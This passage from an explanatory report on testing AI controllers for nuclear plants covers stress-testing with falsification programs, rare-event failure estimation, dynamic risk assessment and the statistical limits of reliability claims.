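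These are reasons to expect unlisted faults to be harder, but the one study here that compared left-out classes with classes that were rare to begin with found a less clear pattern. *A Benchmark Protocol and Fairness Analysis Towards Open-Set EEG Seizure Type Classification* (Bakhtiarvand, Boult and colleagues, 2026) used brain recordings from 206 epilepsy patients. Terrance Boult also co-invented OpenMax. The researchers trained a model on the four most common seizure types, leaving out each in turn, and tested it on both the left-out type and four rare types that were never in the training data.

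Averaged over seven methods, the detection score was 0.57 for the left-out seizure types and 0.62 for the rare ones, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. But when the researchers left out tonic-clonic seizures, two of the methods scored about 0.64 on that type, while scores on the rare types were between 0.48 and 0.55. The score on a left-out type was therefore a poor guide to the score on the rare types, since it could be too high or too low.

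Seizures are very different from coolant leaks, and the model was mediocre even on the seizure types in its training data, with accuracies between 55 and 74 per cent. Doctors had also already named all the rare types, so the model wasn't tested on unlisted ones. However, none of the plant studies made even this comparison.

Bakhtiarvand and colleagues also found that some of what looks like detection of a new seizure type in such a test may be detection of a new patient. For one common type of seizure, a method scored 0.60 on patients who were new to the model but only 0.51 on patients whose other seizures had been in its training. The patients with rare seizures were all new, so this could have raised the scores for rare seizures as well.

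A plant model could make the same mistake. If engineers train it on simulated faults and then test it on a real leak from the records, it may reject the leak only because real sensors are noisier than simulated ones. It would then also reject a real example of a listed fault, and perhaps normal operation. Engineers can partly check for this without a recorded leak by giving the model several months of ordinary plant readings and counting how often it answers "unknown".

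A bad result is easier to interpret than a good one. The ReLU network missed 62 per cent of the steam line break samples, so it was unsafe to rely on for new faults. All three networks rejected every LOCA, but this showed only that one large and distinctive accident was easy to reject in the simulator that also supplied the training data.

Engineers could make the test more realistic by choosing the left-out faults by date. For example, they could train the model on the fault list as it stood in 1995 and test it on faults that operating experience has added since, such as the corroded vessel head at Davis-Besse. Earlier hazard analyses missed these faults, so they are probably more like the ones still missing than a standard loss-of-coolant accident is. Engineers would have to simulate them realistically, with the sensors that plants had before anyone knew what to look for. The test would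 also include only a few faults, all of which have since been discovered.

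## Searching a simulator for failures nobody listed

Leaving a fault out of training tests a model on something its engineers already know about. To find failures they don't know about, engineers can let a program choose the faults. They connect the trained AI controller to a simulated plant, and the program varies a leak's size, location and start time, the errors in each sensor, and which valves stick. The program uses the result of each run to choose the next, and continues until the plant reaches an unsafe state or the computing budget runs out.

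Ordinary test runs find only common failures. Lee and colleagues trained language models to move a reactor's control rods and tested each model in 2,000 simulator runs. The model with the least training data missed its power target by more than 10 per cent in 771 runs, 576 of them during the simplest manoeuvre. Failures this common can be found without a clever search, but one that occurs in one run in a million would have only a 0.2 per cent chance of appearing in 2,000 runs.

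*A Survey of Algorithms for Black-Box Safety Validation of Cyber-Physical Systems* (Corso, Moss and colleagues, 2020) separates the tasks of finding any failure, finding the most likely failure, and estimating the probability of failure. The methods below also differ in which of these tasks they perform.

| Method | How it searches | What it returns |
|---|---|---|
| Falsification | Minimises the margin to a safety limit | An example of a failure |
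| Adaptive stress testing | Looks for the most probable path to a failure | An example and its probability |
| Importance sampling | Makes failures common, then corrects for this | A probability |
| Dynamic probabilistic risk assessment | Follows branching accident sequences | A probability and the sequences behind it |

### Falsification

In falsification, engineers write a safety rule as a margin that is positive when a run obeys the rule and negative when it breaks it. If the pressuriser level must stay above 2 metres for an hour after a leak begins, then

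margin = lowest level in that hour − 2 metres.

The program looks for the inputs that make this margin as small as possible. Suppose a certain leak lowers the level to 3.1 metres, a margin of 1.1. With a level sensor that reads slightly high, the same leak lowers it to 2.4 metres. If the sensor error starts five minutes before the leak, the level falls to 1.8 metres, the margin is −0.2, and the program has found a failure. A pass-or-fail result would not have shown that the second run was closer to failure than the first, because both passed.

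The program can only search over a list of numbers, so engineers must describe anything that changes over time by its value at a few moments. *Large Language Models as Falsifiers for Cyber-Physical Systems* (Arjomandbigdeli, Zhou and Bak, 2026) describes a car's throttle over 50 seconds by seven values joined by a smooth curve. For a coolant leak, seven values for a sensor error, plus the leak's size, location and starting time, would give the program ten numbers to search over.

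When there are several rules, the program works on the smallest margin, so engineers have to put the margins on a common scale. Otherwise it would work on a level margin of 0.5 metres before a temperature margin of 40 °C, just because 0.5 is the smaller number. Rules about equipment that is either open or shut are also harder to use, because the margin jumps between fixed values and doesn't show whether a run came close to breaking the rule.

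*ARCH-COMP 2025 Category Report* (Khandait, Lyu and colleagues, 2025) describes the most relevant experiment, which comes from a yearly contest between falsification programs. One of the problems is a simulated steam condenser, the vessel in which a power plant turns its exhaust steam back into water. A neural network controls the condenser, a set-up introduced in *Gray-box Adversarial Testing for Control Systems with Machine Learning Component* (Yaghoubi and Fainekos, 2018). Between the 30th and 35th seconds, each program had to push the pressure out of a narrow band, and it could vary the steam flow by only a quarter of a per cent either way.

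Each entrant had ten trials of up to 1,500 simulations. A program called FReaK found a violation in all ten, after 45 simulations on average. It works in a loop:

1. Fit a simple linear model to the simulations so far.
2. Calculate which input would give the smallest margin in that model.
3. Run this input in the original simulator.
4. If the rule still holds, add the result to the data and start again.

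No other entrant found a violation, not even a team that had reverse-engineered the condenser model to give its program hints. The violations were small pressure deviations, far from an accident. But an engineer using one of the other programs could have run 15,000 simulations and concluded that the controller was fine.

Part-X, a program that estimates what share of all possible inputs break a rule, can give an estimate that rounds to zero even when it has found violations. On a problem about a line of five cars, it found violations in nine of ten trials, yet the upper 95 per cent limit of its estimate was zero to the digits printed. The violating inputs filled too little of the input space to show in those digits. The estimated share also differs from a failure probability because it counts every input equally, however unlikely the input is.

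Arjomandbigdeli and colleagues used a language model, GPT-5 mini, as the search program. The model received the names of the inputs and outputs, the rule, and the results of its last ten attempts. The table compares it with FReaK and random search on four of the contest's problems. The average number of simulations per successful trial is in brackets.

| Violation to find | Random search | FReaK | Language model |
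|---|---|---|---|
| Car breaks a speed limit | 0 of 10 | 10 of 10 (4.8) | 10 of 10 (1.0) |
| Two cars stay too close for too long | 0 of 10 | 10 of 10 (176.7) | 5 of 10 (58.6) |
| Floating magnet doesn't settle | 10 of 10 (38.6) | 10 of 10 (2.0) | 1 of 10 (97.0) |
| Condenser pressure leaves its band | Not run | 10 of 10 (45.1) | 0 of 10 |

The language model ranked first or joint first on 14 of 21 problems. It needed only one simulation on the speed-limit problem, where it could reason that full throttle and no brake would make the car go fast. Names such as "throttle" and "brake" mattered a great deal. A smaller model needed 25 simulations on average without them and 1.4 with the names and the rule. The larger model did worse than random search on the magnet problem. Its limit of 100 simulations per trial, against 1,500 for the other methods, may have reduced its successes, but FReaK usually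 solved the condenser problem well within 100.

For a plant, a language model might be good at finding failures that an engineer could also guess, and numerical search might be better at finding those that depend on odd details of a neural network. The two can be used together. GPT-5 mini took about 80 seconds per attempt on the car problems, which adds little time if each run of a system code takes an hour.

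### Adaptive stress testing

Falsification may return a failure that needs six unrelated faults in the same minute. Adaptive stress testing looks for the most probable path to a failure instead. If *xₜ* is the disturbance at step *t*, such as a sensor error or a stuck valve, the program tries to

maximise Pr(*x*₁) × Pr(*x*₂) × … × Pr(*x_T*),

on condition that the run ends in failure. Each probability can depend on the state of the plant at that moment.

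The search program is usually a reinforcement learning model that plays against the controller. Sitorus, Tràn and colleagues (2026), in *Co-simulation-Based Safety-Assessment of Black-Box Maritime Cyber-Physical Systems*, give the standard reward:

- at each step, the logarithm of the disturbance's probability;
- at the end of a run that fails, a bonus;
- at the end of a run that doesn't fail, a penalty equal to the distance by which it missed.

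Logarithms turn the product of the probabilities into a sum, so the program can receive its reward step by step. A single fault with a probability of 1 in a million scores −13.8. Two faults with probabilities of 1 in 100 score −4.6 each, or −9.2 together. If both paths lead to failure, the program ranks the two-fault path higher.

Koren, Corso and Kochenderfer (2020), in *The Adaptive Stress Testing Formulation*, point out that the probability of the most likely failure is an upper bound on the probability of any other. The bound applies to each path separately, so a thousand different paths at one in a million each would add up to one in a thousand. It also holds only if the program has found the most likely path, and the condenser results suggest some caution about assuming it has.

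*Adaptive Stress Testing* (2018) describes using the method to search for the most likely near-collisions in tests of a prototype system that keeps aircraft from colliding. It also describes a version that runs two systems and looks for failures that occur in only one of them. Plant engineers could use this version to compare an AI controller with the conventional controller it would replace, since they would learn little about the AI from a leak that defeats both.

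The disturbances have to be realistic, and this can make failures harder to find. Sitorus and colleagues test a ship's collision-avoidance system by letting a model steer other ships towards it. In earlier work, the model set the other ships' accelerations at short, fixed intervals, so they could swerve in ways no real ship would. A later version could only choose new waypoints that still took a ship towards its destination. The paths were more believable, but the search found only near-collisions. The 2026 version steers several ships at once and penalises sudden changes of course. Similarly, in a plant, a program that could change a sensor error freely every second would produce unrealistic errors. Limiting it to a few drift rates would make them more realistic.

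### What it costs to estimate a rare failure

Neither method gives the overall probability of failure. The obvious way to get it is to draw faults at random with their real probabilities and count the failures. If the failure probability is *P*, then *N* runs produce about *NP* failures, and chance makes that count vary by about √(*NP*). The relative error is therefore

√(*NP*) / *NP* = 1 / √(*NP*).

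An error of 10 per cent requires *NP* = 100 failures. If *P* is one in a million, that takes 100 million runs. These would take one computer 190 years at one minute per run, or about 12,500 years at the 1.1 hours per run of the public NPPAD data.

Importance sampling reduces this by making faults more common in the simulation and giving each failure a smaller weight. If *p*(*x*) is the real probability of a run's faults and *q*(*x*) is their probability in the simulation, then

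estimated *P* = (1/*N*) × Σ *p*(*xᵢ*) / *q*(*xᵢ*),

where the sum covers only the runs that failed.

Suppose a controller fails to cope with a leak only if a valve sticks, a level sensor freezes and a pump doesn't start. Each happens independently in 1 run in 100, so *P* is one in a million. Engineers raise each probability to 1 in 2. Now one run in eight fails, and each failure has a weight of

(0.01 / 0.5)³ = 0.000008.

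The relative error is √(7/*N*), so 700 runs are enough to reduce it to 10 per cent. They would produce about 88 failures, giving an estimate of 88 × 0.000008 / 700, or about one in a million, which is the correct value. Importance sampling has cut the number of runs needed by a factor of about 140,000.

This worked because the engineers knew which faults to make more common. Suppose the controller also fails when another sensor drifts in a particular way, which happens in 10 runs in a million, and the engineers haven't raised that probability. The true failure rate is then 11 in a million. The drift has a 0.7 per cent chance of appearing in 700 runs, so the engineers would almost certainly still report one in a million, with an apparent error of 10 per cent. If the drift did appear in a run without the other three faults, that run would have a weight of (0.99 / 0.5)³, or 7.8, and the estimate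 would jump to about 1.1 per cent, a thousand times too high.

Repeating the calculation usually wouldn't reveal the mistake, because the repeats would agree with each other. In an example from KTH's *Importance Sampling & Stratified Sampling*, teaching material from a Swedish technical university, a company's true expected income was 874 euros a day, but every estimate from one sampling distribution lay between 4.31 and 4.53 euros. That distribution covered only days with exceptionally high demand. This made it useless for estimating income, though it was perfect for estimating the risk of a missed delivery, which arises only on such days.

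Drawing half the runs from the real distribution is a partial safeguard. It limits each run's weight to at most 2, so an unexpected failure can't distort the estimate as much, although such a failure is still unlikely to appear.

Engineers can also let a program choose the sampling distribution. *Real-Time Stochastic Assessment of Dynamic N-1 Grid Contingencies* (2025) uses the cross-entropy method to do this for power grid faults. The program draws some faults, keeps those with the worst effects, shifts the distribution towards them, and repeats until the distribution stops changing. *Active learning for structural reliability* (2021) instead centres the distribution on the most probable failure, which adaptive stress testing could supply. Either approach can focus on one group of failures and miss another. *A Generalizable Physics-informed Learning Framework for Risk Probability Estimation*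 (2023) notes that importance sampling needs prior knowledge that is hard to get for complex systems.

Subset simulation, which Beck and Zuev (2015) review in *Rare Event Simulation*, needs less of that knowledge. It splits a rare failure into steps that are each fairly common. For example, the level might fall below 5 metres in a tenth of runs and below 4 metres in a tenth of those. Six such steps reach a probability of one in a million. Reducing the error to 10 per cent would take about 32,000 runs in the ideal case, and more in practice because the runs within a step aren't independent. The ideal figure is far more than 700, but about 3,000 times fewer than plain simulation would need.

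All these estimates depend on the real probabilities *p*(*x*). If the valve actually sticks in 3 runs in 100 rather than 1, the true value is three times the estimate, however small the statistical error. Expert estimates of how often large pipes break differ by a factor of a thousand, so for these breaks it makes more sense to estimate the chance of failure given a break and report the break frequency separately, with its uncertainty.

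### Dynamic probabilistic risk assessment

The event trees in an ordinary risk assessment fix the order of events. Alfonsi, Rabiti and colleagues at Idaho National Laboratory point out that these trees don't explicitly account for timing, and the reactor company Framatome adds that they reduce each step to success or failure. Event trees are therefore a poor fit for an AI controller, which keeps adjusting the plant and so changes when other events happen.

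Dynamic probabilistic risk assessment connects the tree to a system code:

1. The code simulates an initiating event, such as a small LOCA.
2. It runs until something could go more than one way, such as a pump receiving its start signal.
3. The program copies the state of the plant, continues one run for each outcome, and multiplies the probabilities along each branch.
4. At the end, it adds up the probabilities of the branches in which the plant was damaged.

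Suppose a level sensor freezes in 1 per cent of small leaks, and operators then step in within 10 minutes in 70 per cent of cases, between 10 and 30 minutes in 25 per cent, and later in 5 per cent. An analyst with a fixed tree might cautiously count anything after 10 minutes as a failure, which gives 0.01 × 0.30, or 3 in 1,000 small leaks. If the simulation shows that 30 minutes is soon enough, the estimate falls to 0.01 × 0.05, or 5 in 10,000. Similarly, Karanki and Dang found in *Dynamic methods in PSA* that following more sequences lowered the estimated risk for medium-sized loss-of-coolant accidents, because it removed some cautious assumptions. The estimate could instead rise if the AI controller's actions used up some of those 30 minutes.

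The number of branches grows quickly. Fifteen branching points with two outcomes each make 32,768 sequences, or about four years of computing at 1.1 hours per sequence. Analysts can drop branches below some probability, but those are often the strange combinations that a search for unlisted failures should find. Ten thousand discarded branches, each with a probability just under one in a million, also have a combined probability of nearly 1 per cent.

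A fast learned imitation of the system code can replace some of the runs. The one in *Enhancing Resolution and Reliability with Attention Mechanisms in Nuclear Accident Surrogate Modeling* failed badly on 3.8 per cent of its test accidents. The researchers therefore measured how far each predicted accident differed from the training data and reran doubtful ones in the original code, MAAP. This check accepted 37 per cent of 550 accidents, none of them bad failures. It would save a little over a third of the MAAP runs but doesn't solve the problem of growth.

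Some parts of an accident are still hard to put into the tree. *TEAM-SimHRA* (2026) notes that current dynamic methods assign operators a probability of error but don't simulate how a team reaches its decision. *Modeling Common Cause Failure in Dynamic PRA* (2024) leaves open several questions about how to model failures with a shared cause as they develop over time. These gaps matter for an AI controller because one bad sensor could mislead both the controller and the people checking it.

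### From a simulated failure to the hazard list

A search program looks for the conditions with the smallest safety margin, including conditions that the simulator models incorrectly. Engineers therefore have to check each failure it finds before they act on it.

Engineers can start by checking whether the inputs that produced a failure are physically realistic. *Constraining Counterexamples in Hybrid System Falsification* (2020) describes 30 searches for violations in a car's fuel controller. All 30 found a violation, but only eight of the results satisfied the first of two input constraints, and only one satisfied the second. For a leak, the equivalent check would reject inputs in which a valve moves faster than its motor allows or a break closes on its own.

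Engineers next check the calculation. If the program found the failure in a simplified model, they rerun it in the original, as FReaK does. They can also shorten the time step and check that the simulation accounts for all the water. *OperAItor* (2026), a study of AI agents running a simulated chemical plant, includes material-balance checks during leaks. Cutting the time step to a quarter changed the temperatures it tested by about 0.001 °C. The paper notes that such checks show the numbers are consistent but don't establish that the simulator matches a real plant.

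An independent checker is also worth having. The contest organisers could not confirm some of the violations one program reported, partly because the program sampled the signals at intervals and ignored what happened between samples.

A failure found in one simulator should also occur in a better one, if one exists. Koren, Nassar and Kochenderfer (2021), in *Finding Failures in High-Fidelity Simulation using Adaptive Stress Testing*, first search a driving simulator that needs little compute, then adapt the failures to a more detailed one. Adapting them makes sense because a leak that barely breaks a limit in one simulator may stay just within it in another.

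A failure that survives these checks goes to the people who maintain the hazard analysis. A single run is too specific to list as a hazard, so engineers vary its conditions to find the range over which the failure occurs. For example, a failure found with a leak of 43 gallons a minute and a sensor error of 0.52 metres might occur for every leak between 20 and 90 gallons a minute with an error above 0.4 metres. Decision trees can help find these ranges. In *Data-Driven Falsification of Cyber-Physical Systems*, Kundu, Gon and Ray (2025) fitted a decision tree to past runs and used its rules to choose new runs. They found violations in 33 of 37 test problems, which included a system of two tanks. The analysts then look for a physical cause, estimate its frequency if they can, and decide whether to retrain the controller, limit its actions or change the plant.

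If engineers retrain on the failure, they have to keep it and its close variants out of the final test set. A controller trained on a 43-gallon leak should pass a test with a 45-gallon one, but passing would be very little evidence that it can handle unfamiliar leaks. Ideally, a separate team builds the final test and keeps it hidden from the developers. It is also useful to search again after retraining, preferably with a different search program, since the new controller may have new weaknesses. *Adaptive Stress Testing of Trajectory Predictions in Flight Management Systems* (2020) describes a similar division in aviation, where engineers use stress testing during development and test against fixed requirements for certification.

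### What the simulator leaves out

A search can find only the failures that its simulator can produce. It can combine a stuck valve, a slow pump and a drifting sensor in a way nobody has listed, but only if the simulator includes all three and calculates their effects correctly. Koren, Corso and Kochenderfer warn that simplified scenarios can remove the complexity that causes rare failures.

A search program could plausibly have found the combination of a stuck relief valve and blocked feedwater that occurred at Three Mile Island. But a search in the operators' training simulator would have missed the misleading pressuriser level that fooled them, however many runs it had, because the simulator could not reproduce it.

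Engineers can find some unlisted failures by varying effects instead of causes. They could have simulated a hole in the vessel head at Davis-Besse, for example, without predicting the acid corrosion there. If the search program can put a hole of any size anywhere in the loop and set any sensor to any reading within its range, it can find effects that the controller handles badly even when nobody knows what would cause them. However, engineers can't estimate the probability of such a failure, because they don't know how often an unknown cause occurs.

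The method is still limited to effects the simulator can represent. A hole in the vessel head is fairly easy to add, but a search program would not have produced the clogged air coolers and filters at Davis-Besse unless somebody had first thought to model them.

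## How much failure-free testing supports a reliability claim

When a search stops finding failures, the plant owner still doesn't know how often the AI controller will fail. Engineers can put an upper limit on this by running the finished controller through many separate demands and counting the failures. A *demand* is an occasion when the plant needs a safety function, such as one coolant leak from its first symptoms until the plant is stable. The *probability of failure on demand* is the chance that the controller fails to do its job on a demand.

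### Three divided by the target

Let *p* be that probability, and suppose the tests are independent of each other. The controller passes one test with probability 1 − *p*, so it passes *n* in a row with probability (1 − *p*)^*n*. To show that *p* is below 1 in 10,000, engineers choose *n* so that a controller exactly at that limit would have at most a 5 per cent chance of passing every test:

(1 − 0.0001)^*n* ≤ 0.05

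*n* ≥ ln(0.05) / ln(0.9999) = 29,955.8

To claim with 95 per cent confidence that the probability of failure per demand, *p*, is no more than 0.0001, testers need 29,956 demands without a failure. This number is ln(0.05)/ln(1 − *p*), rounded up. For small *p*, ln(1 − *p*) is very close to −*p*, and ln(0.05) is close to −3, so the number is roughly 3/*p*. For 99 per cent confidence, the 3 becomes 4.6 and the number rises to 46,050.

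The 95 per cent means that a controller whose failure rate is at or above the limit would fail the test at least 95 times in 100. It is not the probability that this controller's failure rate is below the limit, which also depends on how likely that was before the test.

A controller that fails on 1 demand in 100,000 is ten times better than required, but it still has a 26 per cent chance of failing at least once in 29,956 demands, in which case it would not pass the test. If engineers decide in advance to allow one failure, they need about 47,400 demands to support the same claim.

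IEC 61508, the general international standard for safety-related electronic systems, sorts safety functions into four safety integrity levels (SILs). For functions that a plant needs only occasionally, each level covers a tenfold range of failure probability. The table gives the number of failure-free demands needed to show, with 95 per cent confidence, that a function's failure probability is below the upper end of each range. The last column assumes one computer and 1.1 hours per run, as for the public NPPAD data.

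| Level | Probability of failure on demand | Failure-free demands | Computing time |
|---|---|---|---|
| SIL 1 | 1 in 100 to 1 in 10 | 29 | 1.3 days |
| SIL 2 | 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100 | 299 | 14 days |
| SIL 3 | 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 1,000 | 2,995 | 137 days |
| SIL 4 | 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 10,000 | 29,956 | 3.8 years |

Passing the test isn't enough for a SIL, because the standard also sets requirements for the hardware and for how engineers develop the software. A hundred computers would finish the simulated tests in the last row in two weeks. US reactors together have a very small loss-of-coolant accident about once in 12 years, so waiting for 29,956 real ones would take about 360,000 years. Nearly all the tests therefore have to be simulations, and any error in the simulator carries over into the reliability claim.

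For a controller that acts continuously, the target is a failure rate per hour instead. SIL 1 then means fewer than 1 dangerous failure in 100,000 hours, which takes 34 years of failure-free running to show. SIL 4 means fewer than 1 in 100 million hours, which takes 34,000 years.

### The 1993 arguments about extreme reliability

Two papers from 1993 argued that testing cannot establish the very low failure rates that some industries require. *Bounding the Black Box* (Levy and Perl, 2026) reports that in aviation, a safety-critical function such as flight control may fail no more than once in a billion working hours. By the rule of three, showing this takes three billion failure-free hours, which is about 340,000 years for one copy of the system or 340 years for a thousand copies running in parallel.

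In *The infeasibility of quantifying the reliability of life-critical real-time software*, Ricky Butler and George Finelli also rejected two apparent ways around the problem. Engineers who fix each fault they find and extrapolate the falling failure rate would still need an impractical amount of testing to extrapolate far enough. The other approach is to have separate teams write several versions of a program and let the versions vote. If two versions each fail independently on 1 demand in 10,000, both fail on only 1 in 100 million. But engineers can confirm that independence only by looking for joint failures, which takes as much testing as they had hoped to avoid. In experiments, programs from separate teams had failed on the same inputs more often than independence would predict.

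Learned models can also fail together. *The Impact of AI/ML on Nuclear Regulation* (2021), a report for the UK nuclear regulator, calculates that if five independent sensors each have a precision and recall of 0.9, their majority verdict scores 0.991. But it warns that all five may miss an object that was absent from their training data. Similarly, five leak detectors trained on the same simulations could all miss a leak that the simulations left out.

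Bev Littlewood and Lorenzo Strigini, in *Validation of ultrahigh dependability for software-based systems*, put the limit in terms of what an assessor can reasonably believe. Suppose the assessor starts with no opinion, so that every value of *p* from 0 to 1 is equally likely. After *n* demands without a failure, the probability that the next *m* also succeed is

∫(1 − *p*)^(*n*+*m*) d*p* / ∫(1 − *p*)^*n* d*p* = (*n* + 1) / (*n* + *m* + 1).

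If *m* equals *n*, this probability is about one half. A system that has run for ten years without failing therefore has roughly even odds of running for another ten. Littlewood and Strigini accepted that other evidence, such as good engineering practice, could justify more confidence, but they didn't think it could justify enough for the most extreme reliability targets.

These arguments apply fully to a controller that must fail no more than once in a billion hours. They are much less of an obstacle when the target is one failure in 10,000 demands, because a simulator can run enough tests. The difficulty then is ensuring that the tests represent the conditions the plant will meet.

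### Adding evidence from before the tests

Conservative Bayesian inference is meant to support a stronger reliability claim from a modest number of tests by combining them with earlier evidence. Ordinary Bayesian inference needs a full prior distribution, meaning a probability for every range of possible failure rates, and few assessors could justify one. In the conservative version, assessors state only what their evidence supports, then use the least favourable prior that fits the statement.

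Suppose an assessor is already 90 per cent sure that *p* is at most 1 in 100,000, and wants to be 95 per cent sure that it is at most 1 in 10,000. Call the prior confidence *θ*, the strict limit *a* and the target *b*. The least favourable prior puts all of *θ* exactly at *a*, and the remaining 1 − *θ* just above *b*. Rates far above *b* would be worse for the plant, but failure-free tests would quickly make them implausible. After *n* such tests, the confidence that *p* is at most *b* is

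*θ*(1 − *a*)^*n* / [*θ*(1 − *a*)^*n* + (1 − *θ*)(1 − *b*)^*n*].

This reaches 95 per cent after about 8,300 demands. The table repeats the calculation for other starting points.

| Prior confidence that *p* is at most 1 in 100,000 | Failure-free demands needed |
|---|---|
| 10% | 57,100 |
| 50% | 32,700 |
| 80% | 17,300 |
| 90% | 8,300 |
| 95% | 0 |

The last row needs no tests because the assessor has already assumed the conclusion. In the first two rows, the method requires more tests than the simple count does.

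*Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems* (Salako and Muhammad, 2025) solves a related problem and shows how much more testing a partial prior can require. The assessor wants to be about 99 per cent sure that software will handle the next 46 demands. With the "no opinion" prior, this takes 4,602 failure-free demands, which agrees with the formula above. If the assessor keeps only that prior's probabilities for three ranges of *p* and assumes the worst within each, it takes 46,861. After one failure, the totals rise to 9,229 and 52,320. Under some partial priors, no amount of later success is enough after a single failure.

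The two sources on this method disagree about how conservative it is. *The Impact of AI/ML on Nuclear Regulation* recommends it for its "absolute conservatism". Salako and Muhammad say its conservatism is relative, because the worst prior for one claim may not be the worst for another, and because the result depends on the statistical model and the assessor's prior beliefs. They seem to be right, since an assessor who is wrongly 90 per cent sure gets a wrong answer after 8,300 tests, and nothing in the calculation reveals the error.

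For conventional software, the prior confidence might come from a careful development process, code that experts have analysed in detail, or a long record of use elsewhere. This evidence is weaker for a learned model. Adelard points out that good development practice works by catching mistakes at each stage, and that engineers usually can't trace a model's behaviour back to a design decision. A record of similar models handling similar leaks would help, but none exists yet for reactor coolant.

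Dong, Huang and colleagues (2021), in *Reliability Assessment and Safety Arguments for Machine Learning Components in System Assurance*, tried to produce prior evidence of this kind by examining the model itself. They divide the space of possible inputs into small cells, estimate how often the model is wrong in each, and weight each cell by how often real inputs fall in it:

chance of an error = Σ (share of real inputs in cell *i*) × (error rate in cell *i*)

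The estimate for a toy problem with two input values and 62,500 cells was 0.00489, with an upper limit of 0.00490 at 97.5 per cent confidence. The same model had misclassified 1.8 per cent of its ordinary test points, more than three times the supposed upper limit, so the estimate was less reliable than its apparent precision suggests.

The cells without recorded data may explain this. Nobody knows the right answer there, so the method takes the model's own majority answer as correct. A model that is wrong throughout such a cell gets a perfect score for it. Dong and colleagues acknowledge that this is a strong assumption when a model performs very poorly in some regions. An unlisted fault could put the plant in such a region.

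### Drawing tests the way real demands occur

The count of 29,956 sets an upper limit on the failure rate for the demands that engineers tested. That limit applies to the plant only if each kind of demand is as likely to appear in the tests as in operation, which *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022) states as a condition of the method.

A training set usually breaks this condition on purpose. By the expert panel's estimates, about 91 per cent of leaks above 100 gallons a minute at a pressurised-water reactor are below 1,500 gallons a minute. If engineers space their simulated break sizes by a constant ratio, as they should for training, only about 32 per cent of the runs fall between those two rates.

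Suppose a controller fails on 1 in 5,000 of these smaller leaks and never on larger ones. Its real failure rate is 0.91 / 5,000, or 1.8 in 10,000, which is nearly twice the limit. It would have a 0.4 per cent chance of passing 29,956 tests drawn in the real proportions, but a 15 per cent chance if the same number were drawn from the training mix.

If the mix of test cases differs from real operation, engineers can correct for this by weighting each result, as in importance sampling, but they still need the real frequencies. *Relating System Safety and Machine Learnt Model Performance* (2025) adds that they also need a validated description of the model's operating conditions, and equipment that keeps inputs outside those conditions from reaching the model. The description would not cover an unlisted leak.

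The tests must also be independent. *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments* (2022) warns that, in the worst case, ignoring even slight correlation between failures can lead to dangerously optimistic claims. The Korean experiment with left-out accidents cut each simulated run into 31 overlapping windows, so 966 runs would supply nearly all the 29,956 tests. If the windows from one run all pass or fail together, the engineers have only 966 independent tests, and they can rule out only failure rates above about 3 in 1,000 rather than 1 in 10,000.

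### Adding the unlisted faults

Even a perfectly drawn sample of known faults leaves out the unlisted ones. Let *u* be the share of real demands that come from unlisted faults, *p* the failure rate on listed faults and *q* the failure rate on unlisted ones. A demand comes from a listed fault with probability 1 − *u*, and the controller then fails with probability *p*. Otherwise it fails with probability *q*. The total is

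(1 − *u*)*p* + *uq*.

With *p* at 1 in 10,000, *u* at 1 per cent and *q* at 50 per cent, this gives

0.99 × 0.0001 + 0.01 × 0.5 = 0.0051,

or about 51 times the tested figure. A controller that seemed to be on the edge of SIL 4 is in the middle of the range for SIL 2.

More testing on listed faults would hardly change this. The table shows what happens if engineers improve one quantity and leave the others alone.

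| Change | Total failure probability |
|---|---|
| None | 0.00510 |
| *p* is ten times lower | 0.00501 |
| *p* is zero | 0.00500 |
| *q* falls from 50% to 5% | 0.00060 |
| *u* falls from 1% to 0.1% | 0.00060 |

To keep the total below 2 in 10,000 without changing *p* or *q*, engineers would have to reduce *u* to about 1 demand in 5,000. To show from experience that they had done so, they would need about 15,000 recorded demands by the rule of three, all from faults already on the list. By comparison, US pressurised-water reactors had three tube ruptures in 35 years.

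The Good–Turing method can estimate *u* from smaller records, but with large uncertainty. In the example with 200 events, the range for *u* was about 1 to 13 per cent. If *q* is 50 per cent, the total would be between about 0.005 and 0.065.

There is no good figure for *q* either. The closest evidence comes from tests on faults left out of training. In the Korean experiment, networks mistook between zero and 62 per cent of unfamiliar samples for known accidents, depending on the accident and the network. Adelard says it may be very difficult to estimate how likely a model is to fail on inputs unlike its training data, and that each retraining may change this likelihood.

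The 1 per cent and 50 per cent figures are therefore illustrations, but engineers can still use the formula to decide where more work would help most. Once *p* is well below *uq*, finding missing faults, or making the controller fail less badly on them, helps more than running another 30,000 tests.

### Between the test points

Boundary-value testing lets engineers cover many of a conventional program's inputs with few tests. Suppose a program opens a make-up valve when the water level in the pressuriser falls below 5 metres. An engineer tests it at 4.99, 5.00 and 5.01 metres, and at the ends of the sensor's range. Testing it at 3.7 metres adds little, because engineers can see from the code that the program follows the same instructions there as at 4.99. The method works because engineers know where the boundaries are and what the program does between them.

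Adelard argues that a learned model may have neither known boundaries nor consistent behaviour between them. Its boundaries come from its training data rather than a written rule, such as a threshold at 5 metres. They may depend on dozens of readings at once, in shapes too complicated to test thoroughly. The model's behaviour between them can also be erratic, and testers have found defects far from any expected edge case. For example, a network could respond correctly at 3.6 and 3.8 metres but wrongly at 3.7 if the pump speed and two temperatures had certain values.

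Testing every combination of input values isn't possible. The Korean networks read 19 signals. Even if each signal had only ten levels, there would be 10^19 combinations at a single moment, and testing them all at a million per second would take over 300,000 years. The networks read five minutes of data at a time, so the number of possible inputs is far larger.

Engineers could interpolate safely between tests if they knew how fast the output can change. If the valve command can move by at most 2 percentage points for each centimetre of water level, and tests are one centimetre apart, the command at any level between two tests is within 1 point of its value at the nearer test. But the limits engineers can prove for large networks are often too loose to be useful, and each extra signal multiplies the number of test points.

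Researchers have used mathematical proof to check properties of some small networks, such as those for an aircraft collision-avoidance system, which have about 300 neurons each. Levy and Perl report that such methods become impractical beyond a few thousand neurons, so a plant owner who wants this kind of proof has a reason to choose a small controller.

Counting random demands doesn't depend on interpolation, so it works for a black box of any size. But it bounds only the average failure rate. A controller that fails on every leak between 43 and 44 gallons a minute could easily pass 29,956 tests if such leaks are rare enough.

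### Can anyone put a number on it?

The Canadian, UK and US nuclear regulators (CNSC, ONR and NRC) state in *Considerations for Developing Artificial Intelligence Systems in Nuclear Applications* (2024) that there is currently no way to calculate how likely an AI component is to fail. They also say that most AI systems are so complex that testing alone can't give any significant assurance of their safety.

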